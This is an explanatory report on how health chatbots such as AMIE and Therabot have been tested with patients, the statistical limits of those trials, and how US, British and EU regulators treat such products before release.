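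Loss to follow-up weakens the evidence on safety even more than the evidence on accuracy. If researchers knew the outcomes of 13,917 people and found no serious harm, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 1 in 4,600. With outcomes for 1,228 people, they could only say it was below about 1 in 410, and even that assumes that people who came to harm were as likely to answer the survey as everyone else. That assumption is unlikely to hold, because people who are seriously ill, such as those in intensive care, are less able to respond to a notification from a fitness app.

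A developer can reduce these risks by first testing how the model responds to emergencies without real users, then opening the experiment to only a few hundred people. The developer can also decide in advance how many dangerous replies would stop the experiment. Phoning everyone who describes a possible emergency would protect those participants and fill the most important gap in the data. If 2% of the people in the Fitbit study had described one, this would have required fewer than 300 calls over ten months.

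## Supervised trials with patients: AMIE and Therabot

In supervised trials, unlike Google's app experiments, clinicians or trained staff follow the conversations live or soon afterwards and can step in. Google ran one with AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. Researchers at Dartmouth College ran another with Therabot, a chatbot for people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders.

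### From actors to a clinic

Google first tested AMIE on actors trained to play patients. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the actors held text conversations with AMIE and with primary care doctors, using 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors', and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But doctors rarely consult by typing, so the format put them at a disadvantage.

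Later studies with actors tested AMIE on harder tasks. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, it managed illnesses over several visits. Google reports that 21 primary care doctors took part. AMIE's plans were non-inferior to theirs, meaning not worse by more than a margin chosen in advance.

Another study tested AMIE under physician oversight. AMIE took the patient's history but gave no medical advice, and it sent its suggested diagnoses and plan to a supervising doctor. The supervising doctors got better histories and plans from AMIE than from nurse practitioners, physician assistants or other primary care doctors, according to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the clinic trial that followed.

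Actors, who had no private information at stake, tended to rate AMIE higher than real patients in the clinic did, especially for trust. Fewer than half of the real patients thought AMIE would keep their information confidential.

In August 2026, after the clinic trial, Google used actors again to test a version of AMIE that consults by video. That was sensible, because a chatbot that interprets what it sees and hears could make mistakes that a text chatbot can't. Google still describes AMIE as a research system.

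### The Boston clinic

Between April and November 2025, Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with patients of a large primary care practice at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The patients had booked urgent-care visits, which at this clinic are prompt appointments for new, non-emergency complaints. Up to five days before the visit, each patient chatted with AMIE on a computer. It asked about symptoms and medical history, checked its summary with the patient, and listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. Every patient in the study used AMIE, so there was no comparison group.

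A physician watched each chat live over a video call while the patient shared their screen. Seven physicians took turns as supervisor. They kept their cameras and microphones off, but had instructions to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- they were immediately concerned that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- the patient showed significant emotional distress related to the chat
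- they saw a potential for clinical harm
- the patient asked to stop

As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor talked with the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any mistakes AMIE had made. The researchers started with ten patients, then paused recruitment until they had reviewed every transcript. They saw no need to change the protocol.

The clinic's triage staff had screened out anyone who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. If the woman with the sudden headache had called this clinic, the staff should have sent her straight to hospital before she could use AMIE.

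### Why some accounts say 100 patients and others 98

| Stage | Patients |
|---|---|
| Agreed by phone to take part | 140 |
| Signed the consent form and started with AMIE | 114 |
| Completed the chat | 100 |
| Also attended the appointment | 98 |

The preprint reports 100 completed chats, the right total to use for safety stops. Results that depend on the appointment, such as whether AMIE's diagnosis matched the final one, are based on 98 patients. Later coverage, such as Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), gives the smaller number.

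One of the two patients who missed their visits was outside Massachusetts on the day of her video appointment, so state law did not allow it. The other had recovered. According to their medical records, neither was harmed by missing the visit.

Fourteen people started with AMIE but did not complete the study. Five had to drop out because the system failed, and seven because of their own technical problems or departures from the protocol. The other two had concerns that the study excluded, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health, but their records gave different reasons for the visit. People like these two will also use a public chatbot, where no research team will notice that they are outside the group it was tested on.

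### No stops, but several corrections

The supervisors did not stop any of the 100 chats. According to the preprint, they made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's description of a past operation as upcoming.

Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, even though the clinic had already screened for them. Someone using AMIE alone would not have received the extra question in one case or the clearer warning in the other. With only two such cases in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

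The Lancet published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. Press reports on that version give higher counts than the preprint's three. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* mentions one chat with a hallucination (a false statement made up by the model) and five in which someone added clinical information. Live Well News says supervisors corrected or added to up to six chats. The preprint's count may cover only the remarks the researchers considered relevant to safety, but neither report explains the difference.

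One patient's doctor later rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possible diagnosis and made the patient anxious. The supervisor had let the chat continue. AMIE may have been right to mention cancer, but the case shows that a chat the supervisor doesn't stop can still distress the patient.

The number of times supervisors stopped a chat is a crude measure of safety, because they had little reason to stop one over a missed question when they could ask it themselves a few minutes later. A better main outcome would be the number of corrections, with an independent panel judging what might have happened without each one.

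### The rule of three

Even if a stop were a perfect measure of danger, 100 chats without one would leave a lot of uncertainty. The formula used earlier for the textbook emergencies, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), also gives the highest true rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with no stops in n independent conversations. When n is large, it has a simple approximation, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3:

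highest compatible rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is called the rule of three. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Using 98 instead of 100 makes almost no difference. The table shows how easily a study of this size can miss a problem.

| True share of chats that need a stop | Chance of seeing none in 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 37% |
| 2 in 100 | 13% |
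| 3 in 100 | 5% |

A chatbot that said something dangerous in one in a hundred conversations would get through a study like this without a stop more than a third of the time.

The 100 chats also tested two versions of AMIE. After 50 chats, the system had become so slow that the researchers replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, which is plausible, but a new model can give different advice. With only about 50 chats per model, the upper limit for either model alone is about 6%.

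Live supervision is a good way to protect the first patients, but using it to measure rare dangers would take a lot of physician time. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations need to be stopped, researchers would have to watch about 3,000 without needing to stop any. If each took half an hour of a physician's time, that would be 1,500 hours.

### Where the doctors did better

Brodeur and colleagues compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with a final diagnosis that three physicians drew from the patient's records eight weeks after the visit.

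| Place of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients (of 98) |
|---|---|
| First | 55 (56%) |
| In the first three | 73 (about 75%) |
| In the first seven | 88 (90%) |

In these figures, a suggestion very close to the final diagnosis counts as a match. The 90% is useful to a doctor, who can examine the patient and rule out most of a list of seven, but much less useful to someone at home. Participants in the Oxford trial were barely better than chance at picking the right condition from a chatbot's suggestions.

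The final diagnosis is also an imperfect reference. No test confirmed it for 52 patients, and for many of them the record contained only the primary care doctor's presumed diagnosis. That doctor had often read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced the diagnosis, AMIE would look more accurate than it was. AMIE tended to do better on these patients, though perhaps only because their illnesses were simpler. Its accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis was confirmed by a test, so this influence probably doesn't explain most of the result.

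Eight physicians, three per case, then rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of AMIE and the primary care doctors without being told which were which. The ratings showed no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but the doctors' plans scored significantly higher for practicality (p = 0.003) and cost-effectiveness (p = 0.004).

In *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) suggest that the doctors did better because they had more information. They could examine the patient, read the medical record, and use their knowledge of how their own clinic worked, while AMIE had only the chat. It makes sense to keep more possibilities open when you have less information, and that leads to more tests.

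The doctors also had the advantage of AMIE's transcript and summary. The ratings therefore compare AMIE with doctors who may have used its help, and can't show how the same doctors would have done without it. A non-significant difference in safety also doesn't prove that the plans were equally safe. Unlike the earlier study with actors, this one had no margin for how much worse AMIE's plans could be and still count as non-inferior.

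The raters could also partly tell who had written each plan, although the researchers had shortened AMIE's lists and put all the plans in the same format. They guessed the author in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right. Any opinions they had about AI could have raised or lowered their marks. Neither the patients nor their doctors saw AMIE's treatment plans, so the safety rating doesn't measure what would happen if people followed them.

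### The nationwide randomized study

The next step is to add a comparison group, as Google's randomized trial with Included Health does. When Schaekermann and Chen announced the trial in February 2026, Google was awaiting ethics approval and planned to recruit consenting patients from across the US who receive care remotely. Google has since said that the trial has started, and in August Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described it as ongoing. Google has not yet reported results.

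Patients in the Boston study felt well prepared, and many of their doctors found the summaries helpful, but the study can't show how the visits would have gone without AMIE. Random assignment would fix this, the study's main weakness. A larger trial at many sites can also include a wider range of patients and illnesses.

The announcement doesn't give the number of patients, the main outcome or how closely clinicians will supervise the AI, so it's unclear how much the trial will show about public chatbots. If a clinician approves every recommendation, the trial will measure how well AI and clinicians work together, not how well the AI does alone.

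### Therabot against a waiting list

The Therabot trial had a comparison group and measured symptoms. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues published it in NEJM AI in 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They recruited 210 adults in the US who had significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. The waiting-list group got access to the chatbot after the eight-week study.

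The table shows the average change in symptom scores since the start of the trial. A larger drop means more improvement. Each condition had its own questionnaire, so the rows can't be compared with each other.

| Symptoms | Therabot, week 4 | Waiting list, week 4 | Therabot, week 8 | Waiting list, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −6.13 | −2.63 | −7.93 | −4.22 |
| Generalized anxiety | −2.32 | −0.13 | −3.18 | −1.11 |
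| Eating disorder risk | −9.83 | −1.66 | −10.23 | −3.70 |

The Therabot group improved significantly more on all three. The differences were 0.63 to 0.90 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium to large.

The waiting list column shows why control groups are useful. By week 8, people with depression who had no access to Therabot had improved by 4.22 points, more than half the 7.93-point improvement among those who used it. People often join a trial when they feel especially bad, and many would have felt better anyway. In a single-arm study like the one in Boston, the whole 7.93 points would have seemed to be an effect of the chatbot.

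A waiting list is still a weak control. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. People who had spent hours with a new treatment may have expected to feel better and answered accordingly. Those on the waiting list may have been disappointed, or put off looking for other help because they knew they would get Therabot later. All of this would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

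The trial also can't show whether Therabot's design matters. Participants used it for more than six hours on average, and six hours with a self-help book or a general-purpose chatbot might have helped too. Comparing Therabot with one of these would be a harder test. But the comparison with waiting has some practical value, because many people who want therapy can't get it soon.

Staff monitored all of Therabot's replies, but only after users had received them. They intervened 15 times over a user's safety, for example when someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. Some users may have received more than one of the corrected replies, so at most 13 of the 106 users (12%) received any.

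That may be a low rate per message, but people use a mental health chatbot repeatedly. If one conversation in 200 contained a harmful reply, and these occurred independently, someone who had 25 conversations would have a 12% chance of receiving at least one. Rates per conversation therefore understate the risk to each user of this kind of chatbot. An advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration discussed such chatbots in November 2025.

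The symptom scores reflect the combined effect of Therabot and the staff monitoring it. If a participant mentioned suicide and a staff member then contacted them, that contact may have improved the results or prevented a disaster. We can't tell from this trial how Therabot would do without that help.

### Liking the advice and getting better

Medical researchers often measure a substitute outcome that is quicker or easier to observe than the result patients care about. A treatment can improve the substitute outcome and still harm patients. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs than on the placebo.

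Most of the favourable results from the Boston trial are for surrogate outcomes. Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the chat. Doctors completed a survey in 44 cases after reading AMIE's material. They found the material helpful in 75% of these cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%, but it is unknown whether those changes were improvements.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied this question at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received comments on it from a language model, and could then revise it. They changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were highly satisfied with the advice. Academic physicians who later read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans.

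But physicians at the clinics had also examined the same patients. Judged against the physicians' findings, the health workers' diagnoses and treatments had improved little or not at all. With the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more negative tests for urinary and sexually transmitted infections. They did not detect significantly more cases of these illnesses.

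The advice in Nigeria went to health workers, so the study can't show how patients would respond to a chatbot. It does show that both the people who receive the advice and experts who read the records can approve of decisions that are no better. The physicians who examined the patients judged the decisions less favorably than the experts did. The experts' approval is the more troubling finding, because the Boston comparison of treatment plans also relied on physicians reading written plans, and a plan can look thorough on paper without suiting the patient.

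Serious harm is rare, so a trial needs many patients to measure it. If 1% of patients come to serious harm under ordinary care and a chatbot would halve that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most developers will have to use substitutes for health outcomes. Whether people with emergencies reached hospital in time and whether anyone's diagnosis came late are far better measures than whether patients enjoyed the conversation, because they are much more closely tied to health.

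### Taking the supervisor away

The main argument for applying the Boston results to unsupervised use is that the supervisors mostly just watched. AMIE generated its replies without their help, so a similar patient typing the same messages alone should get similar replies. The transcripts are therefore direct evidence of how AMIE responds to such patients.

However, the patients knew a doctor was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think made them less likely to challenge AMIE, for example with something they had read online. In earlier tests, many models abandoned correct advice when a user argued, so a study in which few people argue will miss that weakness.

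The trial's findings about what happened to patients apply to home use much less well than its findings about AMIE's replies. Every patient in Boston talked to a physician right after the chat and had an appointment within five days. Two doctors therefore had a chance to catch anything AMIE missed, but someone using a chatbot at home may have no doctor to do so.

According to Hits Radio, the researchers write in The Lancet that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners, told the station that a study this closely supervised can't show how safe the approach would be without supervision.

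Other projects have used looser supervision than live observation. Brodeur and colleagues describe one such project from the company Alan. Included Health describes its own seven-week pilot, in which half of its patients had access to an AI assistant.

| Chatbot | When a person checks the conversation |
|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | During the chat, with a talk immediately afterwards |
| Alan's Mo | Within 15 minutes of each reply |
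| Therabot | After the reply has reached the user |
| Included Health's assistant | In a daily review |

How well a check protects patients depends on how soon the mistake could harm them. A daily review can correct a wrong surgery date in time, but it may come too late for a woman who has been told to rest while she is bleeding around the brain, when even 15 minutes matters.

Developers could use these forms as steps between a supervised trial and a public release. They would begin with live observation and move to later checks only if the number of serious corrections stayed below a limit set in advance. At each step they would learn how the chatbot does with less help, while someone could still contact the patients. Removing the last checks would still be a big change, but a smaller one than going straight from a supervised trial to a public release.

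The Boston researchers could also have learned more about unsupervised use by asking each patient, before the supervisor spoke, what they thought was wrong and what they would do if they had no appointment. The answers would have shown what patients took away from AMIE alone, and the supervisor could have corrected any dangerous plan immediately afterward.

A clinic that screens out emergencies can't test whether a chatbot recognizes them. Researchers could test this in an emergency department by offering the chatbot to patients after a nurse has assessed them, as long as it delays nobody's care. The chatbot would be tested on real strokes and heart attacks, described by frightened people in their own words, and its advice could not keep anyone at home because they would already be in hospital.

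## What regulators and published proposals require before release

Whether the law requires testing before a health chatbot's release depends mainly on whether it counts as a medical device. In the United States, Britain and the European Union, that depends largely on what the maker says the product is for. A company that makes no medical claims for a general-purpose chatbot can therefore release it without review by a medical regulator, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms.

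### When US law treats a chatbot as a device

US law counts software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is intended for health professionals and lets them check the reasons behind each recommendation. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. One example in the guidance is a program that calculates insulin doses for a person with diabetes.

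A program that suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor can therefore be exempt from regulation, but the exemption doesn't cover one that gives the same list to a patient. The distinction makes sense, since participants in the Oxford study were poor at choosing among a chatbot's suggestions.

Commercial chatbots don't currently fall under the FDA's purview, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026, although the guidance, taken alone, seems to cover any chatbot that tells people whether to go to hospital. By then the agency had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, which composes text or images.

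Developers' stated intent and the FDA's enforcement policy help explain the gap between the definition and the practice. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk software. It has long taken this approach to apps that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. It has not said whether the same approach applies to chatbots that interview people in free text.

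If a chatbot counts as a device, the evidence its maker needs depends on the risk. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show that the device is equivalent to one already on the market. The maker of the first health chatbot would have no generative AI device to compare it to, so it would probably have to use the FDA's route for new kinds of device. High-risk devices generally need clinical trials.

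The FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on January 7, 2026, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Three weeks later, its revised guidance on decision support still referred makers of patient software to an international document with the same name as the withdrawn guidance. That document calls for evidence that the software's output has an accepted link to the condition, that the software processes its inputs correctly, and that the output serves its purpose in the intended patients. Most of the tests described so far address only the second point.

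### The limits of "wellness"

Makers of consumer health products can also avoid device rules by keeping to general wellness. Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA does not intend to examine low-risk products that only encourage a healthy life, for example by helping people sleep better or lose weight. These products may mention a chronic disease if doctors widely accept that healthy habits help with it. An app can claim, for example, that exercise may help reduce the risk of high blood pressure.

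A disclaimer is not enough to keep a product in the FDA's wellness category, because the agency also looks at the product's advertising, user interface and function. A product falls outside the category if it refers to specific diseases, prompts a particular clinical action or guides treatment. Chatbots that answer questions about symptoms do these things routinely, so the wellness policy is a poor explanation for why they go unregulated.

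The policy could even discourage safe advice. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a health professional could help, but that notice can't name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment. The FDA wrote these conditions mainly for sensors such as fitness bands. If a company applied them to a chatbot, it couldn't tell the woman with the sudden headache that she may have bleeding around the brain and must call an ambulance.

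The guidance also warns that a product's place in the wellness category does not establish that it is safe or effective.

### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA (2026) linked it to the Trump administration's aim of getting medical AI to market faster. The paper poses 26 questions and sets no requirements. The agency says on the paper's web page that it is neither draft guidance nor a proposal to change policy.

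The paper's main idea for pre-release testing is a "competency-based" assessment, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Doctors take exams and then work under supervision, because nobody can test them on every patient they might meet. A chatbot can also receive far more kinds of message than anyone could test. The FDA is considering benchmarks as the equivalent of the exams, followed by confirmation in clinical use and monitoring after release.

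The analogy with medical training is imperfect because exam scores are less informative about a chatbot than about a doctor. A high mark is good evidence of a doctor's ability partly because medical students have also spent years with patients, so it usually comes with other skills. A language model can get a perfect score without ever having asked a patient a question. Assessment of a chatbot would therefore have to rely more on the supervised stage than assessment of a young doctor does.

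The amount of evidence would depend on risk, which the FDA would judge on two scales: how directly the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the first scale as running from information that doesn't direct the user, through information that does, to fully autonomous action. Advice to go to hospital would be in the middle of the first scale but near the top of the second. The same chatbot might next explain what cholesterol is, which ranks low on both. If the FDA judged a general chatbot by its typical conversation, it would underestimate the danger of its few conversations about emergencies.

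*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices or say how much testing each level of risk would need, both large omissions. The main guidance took years to arrive after the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019.

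According to the paper, companies that build on someone else's model would have to evaluate the finished device, although the model's developer could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information about the model. Requiring companies to evaluate the finished device is sensible because their added instructions can make the same model much better or worse at triage.

RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments had arrived by November. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want the makers of these devices to be responsible for their safety and performance, because they argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The argument is even stronger for a chatbot people use at home, where no provider is involved.

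### The advisory meeting on mental health

The FDA had already discussed one kind of chatbot in more detail on November 6, 2025, when its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met to consider generative AI devices for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair opened by saying the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) defines the devices by their purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a psychiatric condition.

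The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee used a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression as its main example. Orrick's *FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that members made recommendations on the evidence needed before release, monitoring afterwards, labelling and how the chatbot should fit into a patient's care. Safeguards for connecting people in crisis with human help were another major subject, according to AGG's *Paranoid Android*.

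A product like Therabot would come close to this example, but most people who talk to a chatbot about their mental health use one that no doctor prescribed. The committee's advice would therefore apply first to the chatbots that already have the most medical supervision. Experts at the meeting raised the use of unprescribed chatbots anyway. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of language model users had used a model for mental health. It also cites a researcher who told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

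### Britain and the European Union

British and EU law start from the same question about the maker's purpose, but they differ in who checks the evidence.

| | When a chatbot is a device | Who checks it before release |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or prevention | The FDA, unless the device is exempt or the agency chooses not to enforce the rules |
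| Great Britain | The maker intends it for a medical purpose | Often only the maker, because much health software is in the lowest risk class |
| European Union | The maker intends it for a medical purpose | An independent body, for most software that informs medical decisions |

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, said in 2023 that a general language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that one built or adapted for a medical purpose probably is. In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health tools, the agency considers both a tool's purpose and how complex its functions are.

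Great Britain's classification rules predate language models and put many symptom checkers in class I. The maker of a class I device must gather clinical evidence and register with the MHRA, but declares for itself that the device meets the requirements. The British government plans to move more software into higher classes. In 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise it on new rules for AI in healthcare.

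EU rules are stricter as written. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least class IIa, which requires assessment by an independent organization called a notified body. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A chatbot marketed for distinguishing emergencies from minor complaints could easily fall into one of the two higher classes.

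Makers of class III devices generally have to carry out a clinical investigation, a study in people that doesn't have to be randomized or include a group without the device. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes that would put some software in lower classes. The EU's AI Act is also due to add duties such as risk management and human oversight for devices that a notified body must assess.

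Strict rules that apply only to products with a stated health purpose give companies an incentive to remove the health label and keep the function. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it excluded the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, but people there could still ask ordinary ChatGPT about the same symptoms.

### What developers say they tested

Because the law requires little, the public has to rely mostly on what companies choose to publish. OpenAI reports HealthBench scores for its new models, but when it launched its health features in July 2026, it gave no test results for the finished product, such as how often the product missed emergencies.

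Google has published more about how people use its health chatbots. But its Fitbit study tested a research version and did not measure triage. The personal health coach later drew on that study, though this does not mean the coach itself passed a test.

Neither set of published results compares people who used the chatbot with people who had no chatbot. The companies may have run further tests that they haven't published.

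Reporting standards would make such accounts easier to judge. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist with 19 main items, covers studies of language models in medicine generally. CHART, also from 2025, has 12 main items for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Both checklists include items on identifying the model and version, giving the prompts, and explaining how researchers chose the questions and graded the answers.

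Details like these can change how readers understand a result. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their results for each vignette, so readers could see that the 52% under-triage rate came from two fictional patients. But neither checklist has a pass mark, so a company could report every item perfectly and still show that its chatbot tells half of all stroke patients to rest instead of seeking emergency care.

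### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

Raman and colleagues propose a way to decide which tests a particular product needs. A benchmark's makers would first declare its assumptions on a BenchmarkCard. Anyone planning a release would then note which of those assumptions hold for their own users. The table condenses their example, which covers the Oxford study's tests of the models alone.

| Question on the card | Answer for the benchmark | Does it hold in real use? |
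|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the cases? | Experienced doctors | No, patients write their own messages |
| Do the cases include all the necessary facts? | Yes | Partly, because patients leave out or misreport some |
| Is there one message or a conversation? | One message | No, people have conversations |
| Does the model's answer count as the final decision? | Yes | No, the user decides |
| What does the score measure? | How often the model is right | No, the result depends on what users do with the answer |

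The card takes little effort to complete and makes it harder for a company to present an exam score as evidence about patients. Raman and colleagues suggest that conferences require one with every new benchmark. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether the cards change decisions.

The card is the starting point for their version of staged evaluation, which has five steps:

1. Run a benchmark, then compare its card with the planned use.
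2. Collect data on the assumptions about conversations, such as a sample of real users' messages.
3. Measure how much performance drops when these messages replace the benchmark's, and improve the model until the drop is small.
4. Rank the assumptions about what happens after the reply, using earlier research and expert judgement.
5. Test the most important of these with behavioural studies or randomized trials.

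The order saves money because a chatbot that fails with real users' messages never reaches an expensive trial, and it focuses the trial on what is still unknown. Raman and colleagues also want a public database of trials and tested assumptions, so that each developer need not start from nothing.

The proposal sets no pass mark. The people planning the release decide whether the drop in performance from benchmark to real use is small enough, and once the remaining drop is low they "can safely deploy". But a small drop shows only that the benchmark predicts real use well, so a safety limit has to apply to the errors rather than the drop. If the Oxford participants had chosen dispositions as well as the models alone did, there would have been no drop, but 44% of their decisions would still have been wrong.

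Raman and colleagues anticipate the objection that their procedure costs too much. They reply that testing the assumptions about conversations takes only a few samples, and that knowing which assumptions hold avoids unnecessary studies later. This is convincing for the first three steps but less so for the fifth, which may still require a full trial. They also anticipate the objection that better models will make the procedure unnecessary, and reply that benchmark results would still not show how well a model performs with patients.

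### Starting with the first message

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, argue that most tests begin after somebody has done the hardest part, which is turning a vague complaint into a clear medical problem. They call the distance between the two the preformulation gap, which clinicians close by asking questions. In a 1975 study they cite, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

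One of the four test cases opens with a misspelled message from someone who is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. Over the next three messages, the person reveals that they have diabetes, skipped an insulin injection because they weren't eating, are breathing strangely and plan to go to sleep. These are signs of possible ketoacidosis. The other cases concern stomach pain, chest pain and a sore leg that may have a blood clot.

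The researchers gave the messages to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then repeated the test with an added instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, correct dangerous plans, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. With four cases and three models, each condition had 12 conversations.

| What the model did | Without the instruction | With it |
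|---|---|---|
| Gave home-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in its first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asked about long-term illness or medicines in its first reply about vomiting | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Corrected a dangerous plan once the patient mentioned it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

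The models responded appropriately once the alarming facts appeared, but a person who reads the advice about bland food may close the app before mentioning diabetes. A test whose first messages already sound alarming would miss this problem. The exception was chest pain, for which all three models asked questions and listed warning signs from the start, even without the instruction.

In a second experiment, a simulated patient revealed facts only when the model asked. With the instruction, the models asked more questions first, but this did not help them uncover the most important fact, the patient's diabetes. The diabetes came up before the patient volunteered the skipped insulin in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it.

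This demonstration used four cases, each run once per model and condition, and the researchers say it can't estimate how often the problem occurs. They also judged the transcripts themselves. They included no harmless cases, so the test could not show whether the instruction made the models too cautious with ordinary stomach upsets. Early advice isn't always wrong, since someone who is vomiting does need to drink.

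HealthBench has a theme for seeking context, and the Oxford participants wrote their own first messages, so the claim that testing starts too late doesn't fit every existing test. But triage vignettes and exam questions do start with a fully described problem, and companies could easily add vague, misleading openings to them. Hua and colleagues recommend separately scoring a chatbot's questions, its correction of dangerous plans and its final advice, because a good result on one doesn't guarantee the others. They connect this to the principles for clinical AI readiness that Azad, Krumholz and Saria published in Nature Medicine in 2026, which call for stepwise evidence to support stronger clinical claims.

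### The case against compulsory trials

These proposals leave open whether the law should require a trial with human users before release. Developers most readily object that such trials take too long. The Oxford study appeared about 16 months after data collection ended, and by then OpenAI had retired the model it had in the study. If every new model had to wait that long, the public would always be using models more than a year old.

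The participants completed the trial in under eight weeks, so most of that delay had other causes. A regulator could accept results without waiting for a journal to publish them. Payments to the 1,298 participants, at £2.25 each, came to only about £2,900, although salaries and recruitment fees would add much more. A trial with real patients takes longer and costs more, but any company that can train a language model could run one in which people act out scenarios.

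Another objection is that people already use general chatbots for their health, so holding back a better one protects nobody. This is a good reason not to compare a new chatbot only with having no chatbot, but a weak argument against testing. Heavy use shows that people want a chatbot, which doesn't mean it improves their decisions, and the more people use it, the more people its faults affect.

Heavy use of chatbots for health questions makes it harder to decide which companies should have to test them. A rule covering only dedicated health products would have missed most of the health conversations that early users of ChatGPT Health had with ChatGPT. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health. A law could require testing once a certain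 number of people use a chatbot for medical questions, which companies can estimate from their own data. Companies would find it harder to avoid such a rule by relabeling their products, but regulators would need access to the data.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. People who can't easily see a doctor have the most to lose from such delays.

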